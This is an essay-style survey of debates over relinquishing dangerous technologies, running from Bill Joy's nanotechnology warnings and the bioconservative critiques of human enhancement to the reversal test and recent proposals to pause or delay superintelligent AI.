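Joy had taken the gray goo scenario from Eric Drexler, who drew a different conclusion from it. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler (1986) proposed an "active shield", a nanotechnological immune system that would protect the biosphere from dangerous replicators. He also recommended designing nanomachines that would stop working without an ingredient that is rare in nature. Such defences depend on advanced nanotechnology, so people who feared it had a reason to develop it.

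Joy replied that the shield could attack the biosphere it was supposed to protect, as an immune system attacks the body in an autoimmune disease. He thought the side effects of developing shields would be at least as dangerous as the technologies the shields guarded against. Nobody could settle this in 2000 because nobody had a working design for a shield or a replicator. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* still listed as an open question how much harder it would be to build a foolproof global defence than a nanobot able to reproduce in the wild.

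Kurzweil shared Joy's fears and often defended him against people who thought the scenarios impossible, but in *Promise and Peril* he objected to the remedy (Kurzweil, 2000). He argued that nanotechnology was the result of a trend towards smaller components throughout industry, and that researchers with many different goals were contributing to it, so nobody could cancel it like a single project. He also argued that giving up whole fields would mean telling millions of people with cancer that their treatments would never come, and would be economic suicide for any country that did it. Like Yudkowsky, he expected a ban to drive the work underground and into the hands of terrorists.

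Kurzweil offered "fine-grained" relinquishment instead. His main example was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded, asking researchers not to build machines that could replicate in a natural environment. He also cited the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture", in which a machine would have to get its copying instructions from a secure central server and could not copy itself if the server stopped sending them. These limits remove a dangerous feature and leave most of the useful ones. None of Kurzweil's examples applies to a machine more intelligent than people, and it is hard to think of one that would, because the intelligence that makes such a machine useful also makes it dangerous.

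Kurzweil pointed to computer viruses as a reassuring example of something that replicates. He estimated their damage at much less than a tenth of one percent of the benefit of computers and networks, and he expected society to respond far more vigorously to anything lethal. But people improved their defences against computer viruses by recovering from attacks. They could not do that if the first serious attack killed everyone, which was the case Joy had in mind.

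### More's case that relinquishment was unethical

A harsher response came from Max More, a philosopher at the Extropy Institute, which ran the email list where Yudkowsky and Bostrom had argued. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he argued that relinquishment could not work and would be wrong even if it could. He thought six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that offered them wealth, health and military power. He called the idea a "utopian fantasy" and said that coercive enforcement would turn it into a "frightening dystopia".

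More also feared that if responsible countries stopped and others continued, the most dangerous abilities would end up with the people least fit to have them. He approved of Kurzweil's narrower limits but conceded that reckless developers would ignore those too. He therefore concluded that open societies had to move faster so that they would have the best defences. He gave similar advice about AI, arguing that people could not stop non-biological intelligence from arising, so they should absorb it into their own bodies and organisations before it became a rival.

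Joy's critics accepted some coercion. Kurzweil's plan included regulators and computer-assisted police surveillance. Bostrom thought better surveillance could help enforce necessary regulation, though he wanted citizens to be able to watch the authorities too. The argument that a broad ban would lead to dystopia therefore depends on how much more surveillance the ban would require than these narrower rules, and neither Joy nor his critics estimated that.

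The MIT computer scientist Michael Dertouzos objected on different grounds in an article excerpted in Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*. He argued that people cannot say even in hindsight whether cars have been good for society on balance, so they can hardly judge in advance which technologies to forgo. This is a fair warning against trying to weigh all of a technology's effects, but Joy needed only the narrower judgement that certain technologies had a serious chance of killing everyone. And if consequences are so hard to foresee, nobody can be confident that going ahead is safe either.

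### Bostrom's alternative: change the order

Bostrom discussed these questions with Joy and thanked him in *Existential Risks*. He agreed with the critics that bans had limits, writing that it was probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least in a world with many independent powers and little surveillance. A ban that is sometimes broken might be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but one breach of a ban on self-replicating nanobots could be fatal.

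Bostrom later generalized this idea in *The Future of Humanity* (2009) as the technological completion conjecture. It holds that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops. Even if nobody pursues a technology directly, progress in other fields keeps making it easier to develop, until a tiny effort is enough.

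Bostrom described two ways the conjecture could be false. Some technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop, however long people tried. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though science continued. Successful relinquishment would be an example of the second, so the conjecture cannot be used to prove that relinquishment must fail. The conjecture also includes no deadline for developing a technology, and Bostrom noted that people who obtain a capability need not use it.

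People may be able to choose which technologies come first even if they cannot choose which will exist. Bostrom's 2002 paper called this differential technological development, which means trying to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In biology, for example, governments would promote vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying the development and spread of biological weapons.

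A person can therefore support a delay without wanting to give anything up. Suppose a destructive nanobot is ten years away and a reliable defence is fifteen years away. Delaying the nanobot by five years closes the gap, and so does developing the defence five years sooner. A ban that only has to last a few years is also much more credible. A ban with a 1% chance of collapsing each year has about a 95% chance of surviving five years but only about a 5% chance of surviving three centuries.

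Bostrom thought permanent bans on valuable technologies would usually fail, but he was willing to enforce such a delay strictly. He imagined that a leading laboratory had built an assembler, a machine able to make almost anything atom by atom, before anyone had a defence against the replicators it could produce. He argued that governments should then restrict and monitor its use until they had deployed defences. If a country refused to join them and persuasion failed, they should be ready to use force, even a pre-emptive strike.

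Differential development requires judging which technologies are dangerous and which protect people, and superintelligence could belong in either group. In 2002 Bostrom wanted it early because it could help people survive the other dangerous technologies, the same reason he gave Read two decades later. Someone who thinks the first superintelligence would probably kill everyone can apply the same principle and conclude that it should come last. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the arguments in Bostrom's 2014 book, includes slower development of superintelligence among the policies to consider under the principle.

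### Have people ever given up a technology?

The claim that nobody can stop a useful technology is about feasibility, so history can test it. In *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) argued that optimists and pessimists alike assumed too readily that technology determines what society becomes. They recalled that experts in 1974 had expected the United States to have about 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century. It had about 100, because cost, technical problems, public protest and regulation limited construction. Genetically modified crops had also looked unstoppable in the late 1990s, until consumers and governments resisted them. One company earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified corn called StarLink, then faced costs of hundreds of millions of dollars when it contaminated other crops.

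These cases count against Bostrom's claim about commercial potential, because public opposition can make a profitable technology unprofitable. But they don't show that the whole world can give up such a technology. Other countries kept building nuclear plants, and farmers in the Americas still grow genetically modified crops on a vast scale.

Biological weapons provide evidence for both sides. The United States gave them up without suffering the disaster that More predicted for countries that disarmed alone, though it kept its nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. A ban that most countries obey is still worth having for an ordinary weapon, but if a single violation could end the world, one programme like the Soviet Union's would mean the ban had failed completely.

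Human cloning is a better example of lasting restraint. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, and many governments soon banned reproductive cloning in humans. Nearly thirty years later, nobody is known to have produced a cloned child. Yet research continued, and in 2013 scientists in Oregon made cloned human embryos to obtain stem cells. People have come much closer to being able to clone a person and have so far chosen not to, which is compatible with the completion conjecture. They also have little incentive to do it, since cloning a child offers no military advantage and little profit.

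Joy thought the breakthrough needed for assemblers would likely come within twenty years, but nobody has built one, even though no treaty forbids it. A technology can go unbuilt for decades because it is difficult or because researchers and investors prefer other work.

None of this refutes the completion conjecture, because the conjecture concerns the very long run. Thirty years of restraint shows that people can delay a technology, but it is little evidence that they can refuse it for a thousand years. The replies to Joy in 2000 also don't apply fully to every technology. Joy and Bostrom both worried about things that small groups could make without rare materials or large factories, while the most advanced AI systems now depend on specialised chips and enormous data centres, which are easier to find.

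### What survival is for

Better evidence about enforcement would not have reconciled Joy and More, because they also disagreed about how much it mattered to extend life. Joy recognised some of the losses More described, such as lost cures for disease. But More called ageing and death a "serial extinction" of humanity, one person at a time, and regarded holding back the technologies that might end it as complicity. Joy thought people could live well without near immortality.

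Joy had asked what people could do without in order to survive. More also wrote that survival alone was not enough for him. Even if relinquishment improved humanity's chances, he said, it might still be the wrong choice, because he valued the search for knowledge and the effort to overcome human limits. He thought people should accept some danger in order to become something greater.

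## What did bioconservatives object to, and how did transhumanists answer?

In the years around Joy's warning, several philosophers and political theorists asked what people would lose if biotechnology worked exactly as promised. Some of them served on the President's Council on Bioethics, which George W. Bush created in 2001. Bush made Leon Kass, a physician and philosopher at the University of Chicago, its chairman, and the members included Francis Fukuyama and the Harvard political philosopher Michael Sandel.

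In *Beyond Therapy*, the President's Council on Bioethics (2003) considered drugs and genetic techniques that might give people better children, stronger bodies, longer lives and happier moods. It began with safety, fairness, equal access and freedom, but found that none of these addressed the main issue. It wrote that the most basic questions concerned "the benefits and harms of using the perfected powers", assuming that people could use them safely. It also argued that sharing the powers equally would not help if they were dehumanising. The Council compared people who worried only about access to a diner who complains, "The food is contaminated, but why are my portions so small?"

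The Council's own main worry was about how people achieve things. Someone who overcomes a fear by facing it can see how the effort led to the result, while a drug acts on a passive patient who feels the effect without understanding it. The Council asked whether a person who downloaded a physics textbook to a chip in the brain would then know any physics. It also admitted that taking a drug to steady a surgeon's hand is not cheating, because the skill still comes from the surgeon. The argument is hard to turn into a rule, since coffee and sunlight also lift people's moods and few people understand how.

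### Repugnance

*The Wisdom of Repugnance* (Kass, 1998) called for a ban on human cloning after the announcement of Dolly the cloned sheep. Kass conceded that "revulsion is not an argument" and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them. But he thought that in crucial cases repugnance expresses a wisdom that nobody can fully put into words. People rarely distrust their horror at incest or cannibalism, even though they can seldom give a reason equal to it. Kass therefore put the burden of proof on those who wanted to dismiss widespread repugnance as timidity or superstition.

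It is hard to tell when repugnance is wise. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argued in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004) that societies had long used disgust to justify mistreating Jews, women and gay men. Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* describes mistaken predictions from the 1970s that children conceived by in vitro fertilisation would suffer severe psychological damage when they learned of their origins.

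Kass also argued that cloning would confuse a child's identity, turn procreation into a kind of manufacture, and give parents despotic power over their children. These arguments can justify a ban without appealing to repugnance if they are good, but if they fail, the case for a ban depends on a feeling that has often misled people.

### The worth of a finite life

In *L'Chaim and Its Limits*, an essay for the religious magazine *First Things*, Kass (2001) took up the conquest of ageing. He thought it naive to expect that societies could easily handle the social disruption and unequal access that longer lives might bring, but he granted this for the sake of argument. That left him free to ask whether a longer life would be good for the person living it. He described four benefits of having to die:

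- **Interest.** Pleasures may not grow with the years available for them. Kass doubted that professional tennis players would enjoy playing 25% more games.
- **Seriousness.** A deadline pushes people to do something worthwhile. Homer's gods, who have none, lead frivolous lives.
- **Beauty and love.** People may treasure things partly because they know that neither the things nor they themselves will last.
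- **Virtue.** Only someone who can die can give up a life, or spend it, for something better than survival.

He allowed for exceptions, such as the love of learning, and he saw nothing good in the death of a child or a young adult.

These arguments support having some limit, but a life of 300 years is also finite. Kass's answer was that he could find no principle for choosing a longer span. He expected people in good health at 150 to be at least as unwilling to die as people are now, so they would keep pushing the limit back. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that the extra years would be bad for them. A person who grew bored after two centuries could decline further treatment, while someone who dies at 80 with work unfinished has no remedy.

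Kass also objected that an immortal would be so unlike a human being that anyone who chose immortality would be seeking a great good on condition of becoming someone else. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) answered a similar worry about greatly increased intelligence by pointing out that children also become very different people as they grow up, and nobody thinks that is bad for them.

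Bostrom's more general reply to Kass was that nature's gifts include cancer and dementia, and that human nature includes a capacity for murder and racism. This reply is less damaging than it looks, because the Council had made much the same point. It wrote that respect for what nature gives is not enough to decide which gifts to accept, and that people also need an account of what is precious in human nature. Both sides would reject some of nature's gifts, but they disagree about which ones.

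Kass also predicted that mastery over human nature would end in something like Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, with humanity reduced to a "contented cow". Bostrom replied that Huxley's characters are not enhanced and that their rulers have deliberately stunted most of them. He saw individual freedom to choose or refuse enhancement as the best protection against such rulers.

### Equality, authorship and gifts

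Fukuyama's objection in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) was political. He argued that liberal democracy gives people equal rights because they share something beneath their differences, which he called Factor X. It was the whole combination of human traits, including reason, language and emotion, rather than any one of them. If biotechnology changed that combination in some people, he feared, equal rights would lose their basis. He wanted to outlaw reproductive cloning and have regulators judge most other techniques, which was milder than the broad bans that Bostrom attributed to bioconservatives in general.

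Bostrom answered by distinguishing dignity as moral status, the right to a basic level of respect, from dignity as excellence, which people have in very different degrees. He argued that posthumans could have both, and that granting them moral status need not take it from anyone else. As evidence, he noted that Western societies had extended full status to men without property, women and non-white people without withdrawing it from those who already had it. This only partly answers Fukuyama, who was worried about people who really would be superior, because the newly included groups had always been the equals of everyone else. Bostrom's better evidence is that modern societies already protect citizens whose abilities differ enormously.

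In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that a daughter can challenge and reject the way her parents raised her, but not the genes they selected for her. He feared that she would not feel like the sole author of her life, or like the equal of the people who had designed her. He accepted genetic treatment for serious disease because one can presume that the future person would agree to it.

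Bostrom replied that a person whose genes were selected has as much choice as one whose genes came by chance, and more if the selection gave her wider abilities. This addresses how many lives are open to her, but Habermas was also asking about her relationship with her parents. She could have many options and still resent the parents who chose her genes. How many people would feel this way is an empirical question, and Habermas raised the possibility without offering evidence.

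Sandel defended "giftedness" in *The Case against Perfection* (2004). He thought people should recognise that their talents are not wholly their own doing, and that parents should stay open to children they did not design. He also thought that knowing they might have been born less talented gives people a reason to share with those who were. He feared that the successful would lose this reason if they came to see their talents as something they or their parents had chosen. He objected to a drive for mastery that he thought biotechnology would make worse, and he criticised ambitious parents who drill their children for elite colleges on the same grounds.

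### McKibben's "enough"

The environmental writer Bill McKibben was the bioconservative who wrote most directly about stopping. *Enough* (2003) begins with him running a marathon. He explained that the race mattered to him because it showed what he could do, whereas an engineered runner's race would show what the engineers could do. He expected parents to face the same pressure to upgrade as computer owners, with an engineered child out of date by the time a younger sibling was born.

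McKibben credited technology with making lives in rich countries long and comfortable enough, but he thought the next steps would take away more meaning than they added comfort. He would have allowed gene therapy for sick people, but not genetic changes that children inherit.

A person can believe that life could improve and still decline to pursue the improvement because they have enough, as someone with a sufficient income may turn down a better-paid job. The difficulty is who gets to decide what is enough. A healthy author in his forties may have enough, but a person with a hereditary disease or someone in a country where lives are still short may not. McKibben's exception for gene therapy covers some of these people, but it does not help people who see ageing itself as a disease.

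### The case for enhancement

James Hughes, a sociologist who led the World Transhumanist Association, went beyond defending enhancement against its critics. In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), he argued that governments should make enhancements safe and provide them to everyone. He also wanted rights to depend on being a person, meaning a self-aware being with desires and plans, rather than on being human. He was directly answering Fukuyama, and his standard would give rights to any machine that met it.

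John Harris, a philosopher at the University of Manchester, argued in *Enhancing Evolution* (2007) that people often have a duty to enhance themselves and their children. He saw no moral boundary between treating disease and improving on health. A vaccine gives a healthy person an immunity that nature did not provide, and people do not usually praise parents for refusing it out of respect for what nature gave their children. Harris argued that if the reason for medicine is to prevent harm and do good, the same reason applies to improving people beyond the normal level.

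### The reversal test

Bostrom and Toby Ord suspected that many critics of enhancement were showing status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for the existing state of affairs. They cited a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. When offered six combinations of reliability and price, 60.2% of the customers with reliable service preferred to keep what they had, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group received. Among the customers with unreliable service, 58.3% preferred to keep it, and 5.8% chose the reliable service.

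They designed the reversal test to detect this bias in ethical arguments. Suppose a medically safe treatment would make everyone somewhat more intelligent, and a critic thinks the overall consequences would be bad, perhaps because people would become more competitive or invent worse weapons.

1. Ask the critic whether a treatment that made everyone somewhat less intelligent would have good consequences.
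2. If the critic says no, then the critic believes that any small change, up or down, would make things worse. Present human intelligence must sit at a peak, which mathematicians call a local optimum.
3. Intelligence could take a wide range of values, and few of them can be peaks. It would be a remarkable coincidence if people happened to be on one, so the critic owes an explanation.
4. If the critic has no good explanation, suspect status quo bias.

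Sometimes there is a good reason to keep a trait as it is. Evolution has probably given people hearts of about the right size for their bodies. A treatment that made everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and people would have to replace clothes, vehicles and buildings. Bostrom and Ord thought neither explanation worked for intelligence. Natural selection favoured reproduction over happiness, in an environment without reading or arithmetic. The difficulties of adjusting to greater intelligence would be temporary, while the benefits would last.

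A critic might also say that the consequences are too uncertain. Bostrom and Ord replied that uncertainty includes unexpected gains, and they imagined a tribe of *Australopithecus* deciding whether to acquire modern intelligence. The tribe could not have foreseen music, literature, or nuclear weapons, and it is still unknown whether modern people are happier than their distant ancestors.

The Council had come close to applying the test to its own view. *Beyond Therapy* asked whether, if very long lives might be worth less, people had already gone too far and should undo some of the past century's gains in lifespan. It then said that it would not favour shorter lives, and dropped the matter. Bostrom and Ord thought it should have explained why the present maximum lifespan was right. Kass had faced a similar challenge over cloning, when a friend asked whether he would defend asexual reproduction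 if humans had always reproduced that way. Kass replied that no such humans could exist, because sexual desire and the need for a partner had made higher animals social and intelligent. Whether or not his biology was right, he gave a reason for preferring the existing arrangement, as the test requires.

### The double reversal test

A person who opposes change in either direction can point to the disadvantages of the change itself. Bostrom and Ord devised a second test for this objection. Suppose average mental ability is 100, and a chemical in the water supply that nobody can remove will lower it to 90. Doctors have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises ability by 10 points. Almost everyone would accept the therapy, which would keep the average at 100.

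Years later the chemical begins to disappear. If people do nothing, the average will rise to 110. They could keep it at 100 by poisoning the water again. If that seems absurd, they apparently think 110 is better than 100, all things considered. The therapy would also have raised the average to 110 if there had been no poison in the water, and Bostrom and Ord concluded that there was a strong case for using it in that situation too.

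The story works by separating two meanings of "the status quo", the present level of ability and whatever happens if nobody intervenes. Its weakness is that it compares only outcomes. Someone who believes that deliberately redesigning people is wrong can accept the therapy as a cure, refuse to poison anyone, and still object to enhancement.

### What critics found wrong with the tests

Bostrom and Ord limited their argument to consequences and left open whether other moral rules might forbid enhancement. Their argument therefore does not address much of what Kass, Habermas and Sandel wrote. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann complained in 2007 that Bostrom and Ord had not taken seriously any approach to ethics other than weighing consequences and following rules, which leaves out questions about character and how to live. Sandel may pass the reversal test even on its own terms, as Bostrom and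 Ord acknowledged, because he seems to want parents to have less control over their children than they have now.

Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argued that the test needed restating, that Bostrom and Ord had overlooked one way of meeting its burden of proof, and that it was useful in fewer situations than they supposed. McKibben's idea of enough suggests one situation where the test would be less useful. He doesn't have to believe that any change would make humanity worse off. He could say that further enhancement would bring only small gains and lead to disaster at some point, so the gains are not worth the risk. Bostrom and Ord recognised arguments of this kind but replied that the possible gains from intelligence were enormous, which McKibben would dispute.

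A more basic criticism is that favouring what exists may not be a mistake. *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Nebel 2015) argues that it can be fully rational to prefer valuable things that already exist to better replacements. Few parents, for example, would exchange their child for a more talented one. If humanity is valuable in this way, replacing it with something better would still involve a loss. The blog post *Against Conservatism About Value* dismisses this as status quo bias turned into a theory, although it quotes the philosopher Richard Chappell calling the idea the best objection to utilitarianism he had encountered. The two sides disagree about whether the preference is evidence about what matters or evidence of error, and the reversal test cannot settle this because it only detects the preference.

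### What a finding of safety would leave open

Some bioconservative objections were about dangers that might be reduced. Kass called any attempt to clone a person an unethical experiment on the resulting child, but better animal experiments might lower the medical risk. The legal scholars George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi feared that humans and posthumans would try to exterminate each other, but strong laws might prevent such a war. Clinical trials could not settle other objections, such as Sandel's about whether parents ought to design their children, or McKibben's about whether running a marathon would still be his own achievement after enhancement.

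Engineers could not answer these objections, but evidence about the people affected could weaken them. Kass would lose much of his case if people of 150 turned out to be as curious and brave as people of 50, and so would Habermas if people with selected genes felt no less free than anyone else. But societies could collect this evidence only by allowing what the critics wanted to prevent, and Kass thought people could not try conquering death for a while and then reconsider.

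### From enhancement to superintelligence

Bostrom's 2005 paper connected the argument about dignity to the worry about AI. He dismissed the fear of a war with posthumans partly because the tallest 90% of people could already gang up on the shortest 10%, but laws and institutions prevent it. He made an exception for a being capable of taking over the planet, most likely a superintelligent machine, because the institutions that restrain ordinary citizens might not restrain it. Its creator would have to ensure that it had "humane inclinations", and an AI programmer should have to make a strong case that launching it "would be safer than the alternative".

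This condition concerns only danger, and nothing else in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* would count against building a superintelligence that met it. Bostrom wanted society to give moral recognition to all who need it, "flesh or silicon". He was more worried about AI than most bioethicists were in 2005, and he had already rejected the main reasons anyone had given for refusing a safe posthuman future. He thanks Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson for their comments, so they took part in the discussion, though they may not have agreed with every step.

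Yudkowsky had been suspicious of such objections since boyhood. In *Transhumanism as Simplified Humanism* (2007), he argued that if it is good to save a child from a train and to cure a man of 45, it is good to save someone of any age. Anyone who thinks life stops being worth saving at some point has to add an exception to a simple rule, and he saw no reason for one. As in the reversal test, whoever defends a limit has to justify it. He left Kass's arguments about how mortality shapes a life largely unanswered.

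Bostrom satirized the same arguments in *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (2005), a story about a dragon that eats thousands of people a day. When the king's subjects finally consider killing it, a moral adviser tells them that a finite life is a blessing, in words very close to those in Kass's essay.

The reversal test also spread to forums where people discuss AI safety. The AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical research on AI safety, has an entry on the *reversal test* that uses lifespan as its example. The Effective Altruism Forum's *Reversal test* lists among its references a checklist of rationality habits that Anna Salamon, a cofounder of the Center for Applied Rationality, posted on LessWrong in 2012. These pages show that the community adopted the test as a general tool for thinking, but not that it led anyone to want superintelligence.

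The test would in any case be an uncertain guide to superintelligence. In a footnote, Bostrom and Ord warned that it becomes less decisive when the proposed change is very large, because a wide range is more likely than a narrow one to contain a peak. Creating a mind far beyond any human's is a much larger change than making people slightly cleverer, and it would be someone else's mind rather than an improvement to our own. The test is a stronger challenge to someone who wants AI to stay forever at exactly its present level, because they would have to explain why a little more and a little less would both be worse. Someone who would gladly give up some existing AI doesn't have to explain this, because they don't think the present level is best.

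## Why do advocates of an indefinite halt still call it a delay?

Kass and McKibben would have kept most of their objections to enhancement even if it had worked perfectly. People who have called for a halt to AI since 2023 mostly fear that superintelligence would not work as intended, so they have had to explain what they are waiting for.

### What each proposal waits for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the open letter that began the campaign, asked AI laboratories to pause for "at least 6 months". The Institute admitted, in its answers to questions about the letter, that the measures it wanted would take longer. It hoped that competing companies would use the break to agree on safer ways to proceed. Its model was the 1975 Asilomar conference. Biologists had halted experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms.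 At the conference they prohibited some experiments and designed rules for the rest. The Institute credited them with "huge progress in biotechnology" afterwards, so the campaign's first example was a pause that helped a technology grow. The AI companies did not pause, and The Decoder later concluded that the letter had no effect on the industry's pace.

Yudkowsky thought a six-month pause was far too short. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), an article for *Time*, he wrote that a moratorium on large training runs had to be "indefinite and worldwide", with no exceptions. But he still had a rough length in mind. He wrote that researchers had needed more than sixty years to get from the idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and that learning to build a superhuman AI that would not kill everyone could reasonably take at least half that time.

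Two later plans set definite periods, both shorter than the thirty years or more Yudkowsky had in mind. ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies legislators, published *A Narrow Path* in 2024. The plan begins with national laws strong enough to stop anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. Countries would then set up international institutions to prevent rivalry from undoing the controls. Finally, researchers would work out how to build transformative AI that stays under human control. In the Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, ControlAI's founder described the aim as surviving superintelligence and then flourishing.

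The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, recommends delaying superintelligence to a particular year. The United States and China agree to a slowdown that each can verify, so superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The slowdown begins with a temporary full stop, after which companies in several countries scale up slowly. Life would still change very fast during the slowdown. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, economic growth would roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s.

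PauseAI rejects a fixed end date for a pause. Its *Mitigating pause failures* contrasts a "time-based pause" with the one the group wants, which lasts until people can prove that they can build AI safely. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, PauseAI organisers da Rui and Fournes write that humanity should not build superintelligent systems "until or unless" it knows how to keep them safe and under control. The word "unless" allows for a pause that never ends.

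The 2025 Statement would keep its prohibition until there is scientific consensus on safety and public buy-in, and Scher and colleagues designed their agreement as one way to carry it out. They would forbid new training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, about a quarter of the computation used for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and restrict research that could make smaller runs dangerous. The halt would last as long as researchers needed to solve the critical problems of alignment, "potentially decades". They list the beneficial AI that people would go without in the meantime as a drawback of the agreement.

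The newest proposal comes from OpenAI, which is building the technology. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control of the future. They still call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and do not ask for a halt. They want laboratories to agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and to pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. According to the same report, Altman and Brockman do not say where that limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a laboratory that ignored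 it.

| Proposal | What stops | What would end or loosen the halt | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute letter, 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | The passage of time, which companies would use to agree on safety measures | At least six months |
| Yudkowsky in *Time*, 2023 | All new large training runs | No stated condition | Indefinite |
| PauseAI, 2024 | Training of general AI more powerful than GPT-4 | Proof of safety, and democratic control | None given |
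| *A Narrow Path*, 2024 | Development of superintelligence | International controls, then a science of safe AI | 20 years at first |
| Future of Life Institute Statement, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | None given |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Large training runs and the research that leads to superintelligence | A solution to the critical alignment problems | Potentially decades |
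| AI Futures Project, 2026 | All capabilities research briefly, then fast scaling | Progress on alignment, and power spread widely | Until 2040 |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Development past each agreed limit | Evidence of adequate safeguards | None given |

OpenAI's proposal contains a condition that could outlast the others. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes a warning from Altman and Brockman that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond people's control if it is "vastly beyond our understanding". Solving alignment would satisfy Scher and colleagues but not remove this worry. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports Altman saying that the limits could rise with confidence in safety measures and "as human capabilities grow". If people could control AI only while their own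 capabilities stayed close enough to its capabilities, a company that kept its word might wait longer for superintelligence than the campaigners are asking it to.

### What Yudkowsky and Soares want the time for

Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty without a time limit, but they call a world without superintelligence a tragedy. They also write, in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities* on their book's website, "We do think humanity should build artificial superintelligence someday." They want people to back off "for the foreseeable future" and learn far more about how such minds work before trying to build one.

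Yudkowsky and Soares hope for a future that includes more than humans. They say they care about the welfare of minds in general, even ones that run on transistors and share none of their values, and that holding civilisation to 21st-century values forever "sounds outright dystopian". They are partly answering people such as Richard Sutton, a prominent AI researcher, who has asked whether it would be so bad if machines replaced humans. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that humanity might one day have wonderful successors, but they expect a superintelligence built in a hurry to kill everyone and then use up the resources that other civilisations would have needed. It might not even be conscious, in which case nobody would be left to enjoy the result.

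They also have an idea of what a superintelligence should do, called coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would work out what all living people would want if they knew more and were more like the people they wish to be, and would act where those wishes converge. In *Aligned to whom?*, another page on the site, they call this subject a distraction for now, because nobody can yet give an AI any particular goal.

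The same page suggests why people with such hopes would support a treaty that contains no plan for starting again. Yudkowsky and Soares advise world leaders not to discuss what they would do with a safe superintelligence when deciding whether to rush ahead. They fear that governments that discuss its uses will start to see it as a prize and race to win it. A treaty clause on how development would resume would invite that discussion. The clause would also have to specify when, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how long the research will take.

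*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* comes closest to saying how long a delay should last. It points out that countries have managed nuclear weapons fairly well for over eighty years, and says that if humanity could gain another eighty before superintelligence, "that might well be enough". It gives no calculation, and the number seems to come from the age of the atomic bomb, so it is better read as an illustration than a forecast.

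### Making people smarter first

A long halt would be of little use if researchers could not solve alignment however long they had. Yudkowsky proposes making people smarter so that they can solve it. In the comments on the announcement of *AI 2040*, one reader described enhancing adult intelligence as the work Yudkowsky considers most important after an AI pause.

The reasoning is that engineers usually improve a design by watching it fail, but if the first serious failure of a superintelligence kills everyone, researchers have to recognise a bad plan before they try it. People with enhanced intelligence might be better at this. They would also start with ordinary human feelings and loyalties, whereas engineers would have to work out how to give a machine anything comparable. An enhanced person might still be untrustworthy, but people have long experience of judging other people.

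Another reader in the same discussion thought that humanity could be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon, and that the purpose of the extra decades was to produce smarter people. This reader argued that a world with much higher average intelligence would be better "by the reversal test", an argument Bostrom and Ord had published twenty years earlier.

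Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, was unconvinced. He pointed out that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic are already very intelligent, and said that enhanced people might build superintelligence faster and that brain implants might make their users slightly insane. He thought the world could prepare in other ways, such as by improving public debate or by making developers prove that their systems are safe. The other reader had imagined raising the whole population's intelligence by three standard deviations, or 45 IQ points, which Kokotajlo thought would take at least about 40 years even if everything moved extremely quickly.

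A small group of exceptional researchers could be ready sooner, but probably not for decades. A participant who is starting an organisation in this field thought that engineering embryos would quite likely work within the next couple of decades and that enhancing adults would be much harder. If the first such children were born in 2045 and needed 25 years to grow up and train, they would begin work on alignment in about 2070. An eighty-year halt would leave them decades to work, but the 20 years in *A Narrow Path* and the AI Futures Project's delay to 2040 would both have ended long before they started.

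This use of the time is also the most likely to divide supporters of a halt. Kass and McKibben wanted to prevent this kind of genetic redesign, and some of the religious leaders who signed the 2025 Statement may feel the same way. Kokotajlo said he was reluctant to go on about the subject partly because it would "raise a lot of hackles".

### Sincere hopes

One reason advocates call an indefinite halt a delay is that they want what comes after it. The evidence that MIRI's leaders mean this is strong. Yudkowsky praised superintelligence in the 1990s, when he wanted it as soon as possible and was not campaigning for a halt. Bensinger has said that MIRI's leaders thought never building AGI would be the worst catastrophe in history, which would be a strange claim to invent for a campaign against building it. Their interest in human enhancement also suggests they are sincere, because it makes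 alliances with religious conservatives harder.

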